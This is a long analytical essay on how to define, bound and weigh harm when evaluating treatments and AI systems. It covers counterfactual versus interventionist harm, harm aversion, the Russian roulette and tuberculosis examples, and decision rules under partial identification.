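Studies of social media have used repeated measurement to estimate effects for each person. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) followed 479 Dutch adolescents for 100 days. Every evening, they reported how long they had spent on their three main platforms and rated their happiness that day from 0 to 100. For each adolescent, the researchers estimated how happiness varied with time on social media, adjusting for the previous day's happiness. They treated standardized effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as no effect.

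The average effect was −0.08. By this measure, social media reduced well-being for 64.3% of the adolescents, had no effect on 24.4% and improved it for 11.3%. The comparison is between days of heavier and lighter use, so it does not show how the adolescents would fare without social media.

Nobody randomized the time participants spent online, so these percentages may partly reflect unhappy days leading to more scrolling instead of the other way round. Noise is also a problem. The adolescents completed about 92 diaries each, so a separate estimate for one person would have an error of roughly 0.1, twice the cut-off for an effect. If the true effect were −0.08 for everybody, separate estimates would put about 62% of adolescents in the negative group, 28% in the middle and 10% in the positive group, which is close to the published split. Van der Wal and colleagues used a multilevel model, which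 should pull noisy estimates towards the average, so this calculation does not prove that the differences they found are noise. But the percentages alone cannot show that adolescents really differ.

Other studies give further reason for caution. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, questioned adolescents six times a day for a week and found that 46% felt better after passively using social media, 44% felt neither better nor worse, and 10% felt worse. *Changing or stable?* compared social media's effects on the same adolescents' well-being in two study periods and found a correlation of only 0.11. Noise would weaken this correlation, but social media may also harm different people at different times. In that case, the share harmed in one period would be of little use for predicting who will be worse off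 in the next.

### Randomizing tasks within a person

Work that consists of many separate tasks suits repeated measurement better than a course of study does. An evaluator can randomly decide, for each task, whether the worker may use an AI assistant, and collect dozens of comparisons per worker within weeks. Unlike the diary studies, this design prevents the worker's mood or workload from determining when they use the assistant. Workers may still learn from the assistant and apply what they learn to tasks without it.

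The result for each worker also depends on the mix of tasks. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, the same customer-support agent gained more from AI on relatively rare problems, where people have less training and experience. Suppose an assistant saves a worker 20 minutes on each unfamiliar task but adds 5 minutes to each routine one. If 30% of the tasks are unfamiliar, the worker saves an average of 2.5 minutes per task. If only 10% are, the worker loses an average of 2.5 minutes per task, and an evaluator would count the worker as harmed.

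## The case for comparing outcome distributions only

Analysts use bounds, assumed correlations and repeated tests to learn about the share of users harmed. The third position is that nobody needs to know this share to make a good decision, because comparing the outcome distributions of the two arms is enough.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend this view most firmly. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, they reject as "dangerously misguided" the proposal by Pearl and others that doctors should also consider how each patient would have fared under the treatment not given. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's version of personalized medicine "utterly meaningless". Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud raise many of the same objections in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, although they say they are not promoting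 either approach.

### Choosing between two distributions

Suppose a hospital is considering a new drug, and a trial shows that 50% of patients survive without it and 55% with it. Standard decision theory assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is. The hospital works out the average utility under each option and picks the option with the higher average:

expected utility of option a = sum over outcomes y of μ(y, a) × P(Y(a) = y)

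Here μ(y, a) is the utility of outcome y under option a, so it can account for the unpleasantness of a treatment as well as its outcome. Calculating an option's expected utility requires only the results from that option's arm. Dawid (2020) sees the whole field in these terms and, in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, suggests renaming statistical causality "assisted decision making".

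Two different populations could both match the trial. In one, the drug saves 5 patients in 100 and kills nobody, while in the other it saves 50 and kills 45. If the hospital adopts the drug, 55 patients in 100 survive and 45 die in either population. Anyone who thinks the second population fares worse must care about something besides how many people live and die.

But people complain about what happened to them, not about a distribution. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes Bob, whose autonomous car will hit a stationary car within eight seconds. His car steers into a safety fence instead, injuring him much less severely than the collision would have. Bob says his car harmed him, because he could have swerved around the stationary car if his own had alerted him. Statistics showing that such cars injure few people would not address his complaint. Comparing Bob's possible outcomes doesn't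 easily settle whether the car harmed him either, since he is better off than if it had done nothing and perhaps worse off than if it had alerted him.

Philosophers disagree about what such a complaint requires. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three main accounts of harm, in which people are harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been, worse off than before, or simply badly off. Only the first depends on an outcome that nobody sees. An evaluator could measure the other two directly, but they would count a patient who declines despite the best available treatment as harmed, so they are a poor guide to whether the treatment was a mistake.

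### A number that nobody can check

The hospital can test a prediction that 55% of patients will survive on the drug by treating more patients and counting the survivors. It cannot use a count to test a prediction that 20% of patients will die on the drug but would have lived without it, because a patient's death does not show whether that patient would have survived without the drug.

Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that nobody could evaluate a policy designed to limit the share harmed, or compare it with another policy, by direct observation. They also object on political grounds, arguing that patients may believe what they like about their own unseen outcomes, but a government that bases regulation on such outcomes imposes that belief on everyone. Dawid once compared the groups of patients whom a treatment would save or kill to an "imaginary can-opener", a reference to the joke in which a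 stranded economist opens a tin by assuming a can-opener.

Supporters of the counterfactual approach reply that data can set limits on a quantity even when it can't be observed. If 50% of patients survive without a drug and 55% survive with it, the drug can kill at most 45% of patients, so a claim that it kills 60% is false. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, show that data on people's choices can help even when a trial publishes only its average effect.

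In one of their examples, a treatment raises the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. That figure alone allows the share harmed to be anything up to 25%. Outside the trial, half of people choose the treatment, and half of each group recover. The treatment could have helped only those who took it and recovered, and those who avoided it and did not recover. Together they make up 50% of people. As with the women in their drug example, that is just enough to account for the average gain, so the treatment harms nobody.

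The answer is exact only because the figures are extreme. They imply that everyone who avoided the treatment would have recovered with it, and that nobody who took it would have recovered without it. More ordinary data give only a range, and evidence can refute claims outside that range but can't show which claim inside it is true. The objection is weaker for tasks that people repeat, because an evaluator can then measure the average effect on each person. It still applies to deaths and other outcomes that happen once, despite Mueller and Pearl's bounds.

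### Two definitions of harm

Sarvet and Stensrud define harm in two ways. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person's utility with the system is lower than the same person's utility without it:

μ(Y(1), 1) < μ(Y(0), 0)

Interventionist harm occurs when the expected utility with the system is lower among people who share that person's relevant features, L:

E[μ(Y(1), 1) | L] < E[μ(Y(0), 0) | L]

The relevant features are the recorded characteristics for which the decision-maker knows which option is better on average. Both definitions compare the system with an alternative, but only counterfactual harm depends on how the same person's outcomes under the two are related.

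The earlier example of experts and beginners shows where the definitions agree and differ. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

| | Success without the system | Success with the system | Interventionist harm | Share counterfactually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20% | 15% | Yes | 5% to 20% |
| Experts | 80% | 95% | No | 0% to 5% |
| Everyone, experience unrecorded | 50% | 55% | No | 0% to 45% |

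The definitions agree that giving the system to beginners is harmful. They can differ over the experts, because the system may cause up to 5% of them to fail while improving the prospects of experts as a group.

The last row points to a weakness of the interventionist definition. If the evaluator does not record experience, the finding of harm disappears, although the same beginners are still losing. Defenders can fairly answer that nobody can act on a characteristic they do not know about, but the definition still gives a developer who wants a favorable report a reason to record less. If the report gives bounds instead, recording less also hides the proof of harm, because the lower bound falls to zero. But the upper bound rises from 12.5% to 45%, which makes the report look worse in that respect.

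At the other extreme, if the records predicted every outcome with certainty, each person's expected utility would equal their actual utility, so the two definitions would coincide.

### Mueller and Pearl's answer

In a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's paper, Mueller and Pearl argued that a "counterfactual approach is vital for effective decision-making policies" and strongly objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker could do without it. As evidence, they used their invented drug, which helps men on average but, according to an analysis that adds data on people's choices, kills 21% of them.

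Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl had used the choice data only in the counterfactual analysis. An interventionist can use those data too, by treating what a patient would choose as a relevant feature.

In the trial, 49% of men survive with the drug. Men who would choose the drug and survive also make up 49% of all men. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves zero, so every man who avoids the drug would die if he took it. The same subtraction gives the other rates.

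| | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would take it | 0% | 70% |
| Men who would avoid it | 70% | 0% |
| Women who would take it | 0% | 27% |
| Women who would avoid it | 70% | 100% |

The drug is therefore harmful in the interventionist sense only for men who would avoid it. They are also the only people it harms in the counterfactual sense. A doctor who looks only at survival rates would let men choose for themselves and give the drug to every woman, without working out how many people it kills.

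Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. If the trial and the choice data come from comparable populations, the cases in which the data prove that the drug kills somebody are exactly those in which they show that it lowers survival among people who would take it or among people who would avoid it. The same holds for a trial alone. Kallus's lower bound fits this result, since it is above zero only if some recorded type of user loses on average. Both sides can therefore reach his finding that a move from private to public counseling would harm some French job seekers.

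The share of men harmed is an exact number because every row of the table contains a 0% or a 100%. Dawid and Senn call the equivalent condition for a trial without choice data "a most unusual state of affairs".

Mueller and Pearl also compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they consider indispensable even for analyzing real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that mathematicians have repeatedly looked for ways to get the same results without imaginary numbers. They use counterfactual language themselves and do not want to ban it, but they urge caution where it leads to different answers.

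Only one side of this dispute thinks the share of users harmed should affect a decision, so the two sides differ on more than vocabulary. Greenland (2005), in *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"*, described Dawid's methods as "isomorphic to counterfactuals" and saw the disagreement as mostly one of labeling and emphasis. This is right for average effects, which both sides calculate from the same data, but not for the share harmed.

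The proof in the rejoinder concerns whether the data establish any harm, not how much there may be. Suppose a system raises success from 80% to 95% in one group and from 50% to 65% in another. Neither analysis proves harm in either group, but the system could harm up to 5% of people in the first and up to 35% in the second. Both groups gain 15 percentage points, so if only success counts, an interventionist has no reason to treat them differently, though someone who gives extra weight to causing harm may. The proof answers Mueller and Pearl's claim that only counterfactual analysis can detect harm, but leaves open whether the amount of counterfactual harm should matter.

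### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Some researchers interpret the maxim "first, do no harm" as a reason to use an asymmetric counterfactual utility, which counts making a person worse off more heavily than making a person better off by the same amount. Suppose a hospital gives each patient saved a score of +1 and each patient killed a score of −w. If the drug raises survival by t and kills a share h of patients, it saves h + t. The total score is

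(h + t) − wh = t − (w − 1)h

With an average gain of 5 percentage points and a weight of 2 on harm, the hospital would reject the drug if it killed more than 5% of patients. Rejecting it would lead to 50 more deaths per 1,000 patients than adopting it. For this reason, Sarvet and Stensrud object that "in general, more people will die" under such policies. Dawid and Senn similarly object that weighting harm sacrifices recoveries.

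Supporters of the weighting can accept this arithmetic. They think a death the hospital causes is worse than one it fails to prevent, so minimizing total deaths is not the only aim. Many people share this intuition. Sarvet and Stensrud do not show that it is mistaken, but they dispute that medicine and law require it.

Proponents of comparing only outcome distributions point to the standard of due care in medical ethics. A doctor who chooses between two accepted treatments with equal survival rates has met this standard, even though some patients would have lived on one and died on the other. If meeting the standard means doing no harm, then "harm" in the maxim "do no harm" cannot mean counterfactual harm.

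In US malpractice law, a provider is liable only if the bad outcome would not have occurred "but for" the provider's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud note that on one interpretation, the provider must have been able to determine this at the time of treatment. Liability would then require certainty that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. Survival rates of 0% with the treatment and 100% without it establish that, so no joint distribution is needed.

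This argument depends on the demand for certainty. Suppose a court asked instead whether the treatment was more likely than not to make the patient worse off. If similar patients survive 70% of the time without the treatment and 40% with it, the probability that it does is between 30% and 60%, so the court could not decide the case from the survival rates alone.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give an example where extra weight on harm seems reasonable. They adapt it from a game of Russian roulette, where the same arithmetic leads to absurd recommendations. A judge can release people before trial or impose cash bail, which may keep them in jail. About 83% avoid rearrest if released and 86% if the judge imposes bail. If a person's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of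 people but causes the rearrest of 12% who would have avoided it if released. A judge might reasonably think the prevented rearrests do not justify the ones that bail causes.

An interventionist can reach the same decision in another way. Bail is itself a burden, and the utility can depend on the option as well as the outcome. Bail prevents a net 2.4 rearrests per 100 people, so release is better if imposing bail on one person is more than 2.4% as bad as one rearrest. This calculation needs no assumption about independence. But it gives no special weight to people who are rearrested because of bail, and Koch and colleagues' judge may think they deserve it. Neither Dawid and Senn's appeal to standard decision theory nor the argument from unobservability justifies giving them no special weight.

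Supporters of the weighting have a problem too, because a trial usually cannot determine the score. Koch and colleagues explain that arm results determine an expected counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on just one of the two potential outcomes. If people whom the system does not affect score zero, the utility is additive only when harm and benefit have equal weight. With any extra weight on harm, the arm results give only a range for the expected utility.

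Suppose a drug raises survival from 70% to 82% and the hospital counts each death it causes twice. The drug may kill anywhere from 0% to 18% of patients, so its score per 100 patients lies between +12 and −6. Rejecting the drug scores zero. A hospital that wants the best worst-case score would reject the drug, because −6 is below zero. A hospital that wants to limit its largest possible regret would adopt it, because wrongly adopting it loses at most 6 points, while wrongly rejecting it loses up to 12. Enrolling more patients in the trial would not resolve this disagreement. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that choosing between such rules is a further subjective decision, which interventionists do not have to make. Interventionists must still choose utilities, which Sarvet and Stensrud also describe as highly subjective.

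### What an evaluator would publish

An evaluator who took this view would publish the full distribution of outcomes in each arm and the average effect in every subgroup large enough to measure. The subgroup results matter more here than in a report of bounds on the share of users harmed, because only they can reveal interventionist harm in part of a population that gains overall.

The evaluator would also state how bad each outcome is. Suppose a trial of a financial chatbot produces these invented results.

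| Outcome | Utility | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off financially | 1 | 60% | 65% |
| No better off | 0 | 39.8% | 34.7% |
| Ruinous mistake | −100 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Expected utility | | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The chatbot raises the share of good outcomes by 5 percentage points but lowers expected utility, so it causes interventionist harm. A reader who weighs ruin less than 50 times as heavily as a good outcome would reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

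Comparing distributions is thus compatible with great caution about severe outcomes. It can even be more cautious than counting the people harmed, because a count ignores how much each person loses, an objection Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They also use a hypothetical comparison of tuberculosis treatments to argue that minimizing this count can produce a circular ranking of treatments. A harm threshold only partly answers the severity objection, since everyone beyond the threshold still counts equally.

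Under this view, a user whom the chatbot leads into ruin counts the same as one who would have been ruined anyway. The evaluator would report that ruinous mistakes rose from 0.2% to 0.3%, but would see no need to add that the chatbot may have caused anywhere from a third to all of its users' ruinous mistakes. Readers who want that range can still calculate it from the two published rates.

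## Whether weighting harm above benefit leads to incoherent decisions

Whether a decision-maker needs to know the share harmed depends on how they weigh harm against benefit. If harming one person counts as much as helping another, the average effect is enough. If it counts for more, the right decision can differ between two systems with the same average effect. Many people find the extra weight natural. Critics argue that it leads to choices nobody would defend, such as keeping the deadlier of two guns or switching between treatments in a circle.

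### How the extra weight enters a decision

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) scores the decision to treat a person by which of the four groups that person belongs to.

| Group | Score for treating, compared with not treating |
|---|---|
| Helped | g − c |
| Harmed | −l − c |
| Fine either way | −c |
| Badly off either way | −c |

Here g is the value of helping somebody, l is the loss from harming somebody, and c is the cost of the treatment itself. This is an asymmetric counterfactual utility if l and g differ. With an average effect of t and a share harmed of h, the expected score is

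g(t + h) − lh − c = gt − (l − g)h − c

Let g be the value of helping one user, l the loss from harming one, and c the cost of treating one. Let h be the share of users harmed and t the average effect, which is the share helped minus the share harmed. When l equals g, the share harmed doesn't affect the decision. When l is larger than g, the treatment is worth giving only if t is at least (l/g − 1)h + c/g. Ben-Michael and colleagues also allow l to be smaller than g, which favors treating because failing to help then counts as worse than doing harm.

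Richens and colleagues motivate the extra weight on harm by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favor the first.

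Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, so the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 20% for each. Doctors could not tell the treatments apart from survival rates alone. To prefer the first, they would need other information, such as what the patients died of.

Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, and they call λ "harm aversion". For a yes-or-no outcome and a treatment without cost, λ equals l/g − 1. For other outcomes, their measure of harm includes how much each person loses.

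Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In one example, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

- An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000.
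- An assistant that penalizes variance may shrink or cancel the investment, and it never makes the trade that is certain to help.
- An assistant that penalizes harm either enlarges the investment or makes the trade, depending on λ, and never reduces Alice's expected return.

The third assistant can calculate harm exactly because every option acts on the same market return, but someone with only trial data has to assume how the outcomes are paired. Richens and colleagues apply their rule to doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a statistical model fitted to trial data. The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day, but with a λ of 100 the rule chooses 17.3 mg. They calculate that a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how effects vary.

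### Blame for errors caused by AI

Organizations that deploy AI may have a more practical reason to weigh harm heavily, since they get blamed for it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) opens with Cruise, a General Motors company that ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco. A September 2023 report found that its taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged them about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew Cruise's license, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo argue that a human driver would not have made this mistake, and that overall safety rates seem to have played little part in the decision.

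They then work through an invented example in which clinicians use AI to read cancer scans. Every outcome has an ordinary utility for the clinic, regardless of its cause. An outcome that the AI changed also has an extra score, which counts only if a later review traces the change to the AI.

| What the AI changed | Patients per 1,000 | Extra score | Chance that a review notices |
|---|---|---|---|
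| Clinician finds a cancer they would have missed | 25 | +5 | 1% |
| Clinician misses a cancer they would have found | 10 | −30 | 80% |
| Clinician raises a false alarm | 70 | −2 | 10% |
| Clinician avoids a false alarm | 90 | +5 | 1% |

With only the ordinary utilities counted, the AI raises the clinic's expected utility per patient from 0.18 to 0.40. The extra scores subtract 0.248, of which 0.24 comes from the missed cancers. That leaves a total of 0.152, which is below 0.18, so the clinic scores better without the AI even though diagnoses are more accurate with it.

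The result depends heavily on what reviewers notice. If they credited the AI with 80% of the extra cancers found, instead of 1%, the clinic's expected utility would be about 0.25 and it would use the system. The clinic could also change how it uses the AI. In a simulation by Lehner and Yeo, clinicians accepted the AI's confident positive readings and judged all other scans unaided. This removed almost all of the penalty, and patients still benefited.

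A weight based on blame does not measure how bad an error is for the patient. It also depends on a reviewer's opinion of what the clinician would have seen unaided, and Lehner and Yeo expect reviewers to overestimate this because of hindsight. Blame and hindsight are reasons to expect companies and hospitals to act as if harm counts for more than benefit, but they do not show that it should.

### Keeping the deadlier gun

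Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, argue that weighting harm above benefit can lead to absurd advice. In their example, someone has to play Russian roulette with a revolver that kills with probability 1/6, but may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Anybody would switch. Gelman and Mikhaeil score the switch at +0.5 if it saves the player and −1 if it kills them, and assume that the two guns' results are independent.

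| Result for the player | Calculation | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives with either gun | 5/6 × 6/7 | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies with either gun | 1/6 × 1/7 | 1/42 | 0 |
| The switch saves them | 1/6 × 6/7 | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| The switch kills them | 5/6 × 1/7 | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule, a player should keep the more dangerous gun. The switch saves six players for every five it kills, so any weight above 1.2, not just 2, gives the same result.

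The score depends on assuming independence, because the two survival rates alone allow the switch to kill anywhere from none to 6/42 of players, which gives scores from +1/84 to −5/84. But independence is hard to dispute for two separately spun cylinders.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to stop treating the result of a spin as a fact about the player. They use stochastic potential outcomes, which are chance processes, so the same person could fare differently on a repeat. Every player then has a 5/6 chance of survival with the first gun and a 6/7 chance with the second. The switch improves everybody's chances and harms nobody, and its score is

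0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84

The remedy is to average over the spins before comparing the guns, whereas the original rule compares the two results for each player and then averages the scores.

This does not remove the extra weight in every case. Suppose the current antidote to an otherwise fatal snakebite works for everybody except the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works for everybody except the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. Doctors do not know who has either condition and can give only one antidote. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, and the score for switching is again −1/21. But the switch would kill the 5 people in 42 who have only the second condition. Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the original calculation here, so a doctor who gives extra weight to harm would stay with the old antidote.

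Gelman and Mikhaeil admit that the line between the two cases can be blurred. In one example, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. The numbers determine in advance who leaves, as genes do in the snakebite case, but are otherwise unrelated to anything of interest about the customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat who leaves as a matter of chance. Anyone who uses their remedy therefore has to judge which differences between people matter. This also applies when the remedy is used for AI systems, whose answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run.

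### A circle of tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active, can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Outcomes range from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
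| 2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics harm patients who end up with outcome 2 but would have had outcome 4 without treatment. Half of all patients end up with outcome 2. The antibiotics can have saved at most 1/6 of all patients from death, so between 1/3 and 1/2 of all patients are worse off. The same reasoning gives the other bounds.

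| Switch | Share who benefit | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

If a hospital changed treatment whenever doing so would help at least as many patients as it harmed, it would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. This would happen under any joint distribution of the outcomes.

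If each outcome's number is also its utility, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so a decision-maker who considers only expected utility is indifferent between them. If the outcomes are instead worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics have the highest expected utility at 6, followed by weak ones at 5 and no treatment at 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Ranking the options by expected utility is never circular, but Sawant and Stensrud note that it can produce any order of the three, depending on the utilities chosen.

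The circle arises because the hospital's rule counts people, so a patient who avoids some side effects counts as much as one who avoids death. Extra weight on harm is not the cause, since the rule weighs harm and benefit equally. With a yes-or-no outcome, a hospital that gives harm at least as much weight as benefit cannot get into such a circle, because it never accepts a switch that lowers the success rate.

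A large enough weight on harm also prevents the cycle here, but it makes decisions depend on current practice. If harm counts for more than twice as much as benefit, a hospital that offers no treatment will not switch to strong antibiotics, and one that already offers them will not stop. Two hospitals with the same patients and values would keep giving different care because they started with different treatment policies.

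### What the preferences are about

Koch and colleagues reply that the critics test the wrong thing for coherence. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, a decision-maker ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and these preferences are coherent if they satisfy four axioms.

- **Completeness:** the decision-maker can compare any two distributions.
- **Transitivity:** the ranking contains no circles.
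- **Independence:** mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximizing an expected utility. Koch and colleagues keep the axioms but have the decision-maker rank distributions over full records, each consisting of the decision and the outcomes the person would have under every option. A death that the drug caused can then have a different utility from a death that would have happened anyway. The same theorem applies, so a decision-maker who gives extra weight to harm can satisfy every axiom.

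Violations appear when somebody "projects" these preferences onto realized outcomes, looking only at how the decision-maker ranks the treatments by what happens to patients. In the tuberculosis example, the hospital's first choice concerns how patients would do with strong antibiotics and with nothing, and its second concerns how they would do with weak antibiotics and with strong ones. The three choices do not contradict each other because they are about different pairs of outcomes.

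This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the hospital still has to choose an option for each patient. Koch and colleagues show that it can avoid circular rankings by fixing the full list of options in advance and scoring each option in light of the whole list. The ranking of two treatments may then depend on which other options are on the list.

The hospital could also measure all harm against one fixed baseline, as Richens and colleagues do. Suppose the baseline is no treatment, λ is 1, the outcome numbers are the utilities, and each patient's outcomes under the different options are independent. The scores are then 3.5 for no treatment, 2.81 for weak antibiotics and 2.67 for strong antibiotics. This avoids circular preferences, but the highest-scoring option is the one under which one patient in six dies. That option has an advantage because a baseline cannot harm anyone compared with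 itself.

Koch and colleagues accept the arithmetic of the two-gun example but reply that no utility function suits every decision. Their bail example uses the same probabilities as this Russian roulette example, with release in place of the deadlier gun, and there a judge may reasonably prefer to release people. They add that an ordinary utility function can lead to an equally absurd choice. If it includes a large enough penalty for switching, the deadlier gun again has the higher expected utility. Such a penalty makes sense for some decisions but not for this one.

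### Objections to the stochastic remedy

Koch and colleagues also argue that Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is ambiguous. If y0 and y1 are a player's results with the old and the new gun (1 for survival, 0 for death), the original score for switching can be written as

0.5(1 − y0)y1 − y0(1 − y1)

This matches the table of scores for all four groups. But replacing the outcomes with the survival probabilities, 5/6 and 6/7, gives −1/21 again. Using probabilities in place of outcomes therefore does not determine which gun to choose until someone also picks a formula.

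Another objection is that the remedy gives up the effect of the extra weight on harm, which it was meant to save. Koch and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two options and under mild conditions, some ordinary utility would lead to the same recommendations. The extra weight can still matter when one decision must cover several types of people. In the earlier example, the system raises the success rate by 15 percentage points for experts and lowers it by 5 for beginners, who make up half of users. If losses count four times as much as gains, the score is 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 4 × 5 = −2.5, so a decision-maker making one choice for everybody would reject the system despite its average gain of 5 points. This score puts extra weight on interventionist harm, and a trial can measure everything needed to calculate it.

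Koch and colleagues' last objection is that the remedy can violate the independence axiom. In their example, it gives the same score to a treatment that kills everybody and one that saves 40% of people and kills 60%. This objection is weaker, because the example depends on scoring each option separately. Gelman and Mikhaeil score only the switch from one option to the other, and their formula ranks the second treatment higher.

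### What coherence leaves open

Coherent preferences do not make the share harmed easier to measure. As mentioned earlier, Koch and Imai's *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that trial data determine which policy scores higher only if the utility is additive. The later paper with Strzalecki identifies the corresponding axiom, that the decision-maker must not care how outcomes are paired within a person. An additive utility can express some preferences that no ordinary utility can when there are three or more options, but with only two it always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility.

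Koch and colleagues offer some evidence that people have counterfactual preferences. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so no utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices, but one that also includes regret about the option not taken can.

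Gelman responded to the paper by Koch and colleagues in May 2026, hoping it would help clear up the issues. Gelman still did not see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals, and had never thought "regret" made sense as a concept in decision theory.

Koch and colleagues are right that giving extra weight to harm need not be a logical mistake, but, as the critics point out, it can lead to circular preferences or a preference for more deaths when we look only at what happens to people. These claims are compatible because they concern different domains, and no theorem determines which domain a hospital or an AI company should care about. Coherence is also a weak test, since a hospital that cared twice as much about patients born on a Tuesday could satisfy all four axioms too.

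The remaining disagreement is ethical. Few people would accept a higher risk of death in Russian roulette just because a different spin of the cylinder would have killed different players. More people may hesitate when a change would kill patients with a particular gene, or when a court's decision leads to an arrest that would not otherwise have happened. Anyone who wants to give extra weight to harm has to explain which of these cases a new AI system resembles and why the existing arrangement should be the baseline.

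### Choosing when only the range is known

A decision-maker who has settled on a weight still has to act without knowing the share harmed. Let w = l/g be the weight on harm relative to benefit, and suppose the system costs nothing to use. Its score is then t − (w − 1)h. Suppose also that the system helps on average, so h could be anything from zero to a maximum H.

Ben-Michael and colleagues derive a cautious rule for each of several standards of comparison.

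- **Deferring to the status quo.** The decision-maker adopts the system only if it would beat the status quo in the worst case, which requires t ≥ (w − 1)H.
- **Minimax regret.** The standard is the choice the decision-maker would make if they knew h. Wrongly rejecting the system loses at most t, and wrongly adopting it loses at most (w − 1)H − t. Adopting has the smaller maximum loss if t ≥ (w − 1)H/2.
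- **Deferring to adoption.** The decision-maker rejects the system only if it would score below zero even in the best case. A system with an average gain and a minimum harm of zero always passes.

The table gives the largest weight on harm at which the first two rules would still adopt a system.

| Success rate without and with the system | Largest possible share harmed | Deferring to the status quo | Minimax regret |
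|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 45% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 70% and 82% | 18% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 90% and 95% | 5% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% and 95% | 5% | 4 | 7 |

Knowing users' characteristics can sometimes make the rules agree. The first row could be the overall result for the experts and beginners in the earlier example, and the last row is the result for the experts alone. If the weight is 2 and only the overall result is known, the first two rules reject the system and the third adopts it. Given separate results for each group, all three would give the system to experts and withhold it from beginners, whose success rate falls.

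Rules that guard against the worst case can be extremely conservative. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) shows that in a broad class of problems, a decision-maker who maximizes worst-case welfare can ignore all the data. It also finds that minimizing regret sometimes means choosing at random when the data leave a wide enough range of possible effects. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) also derives a regret rule that treats only a fraction of people.

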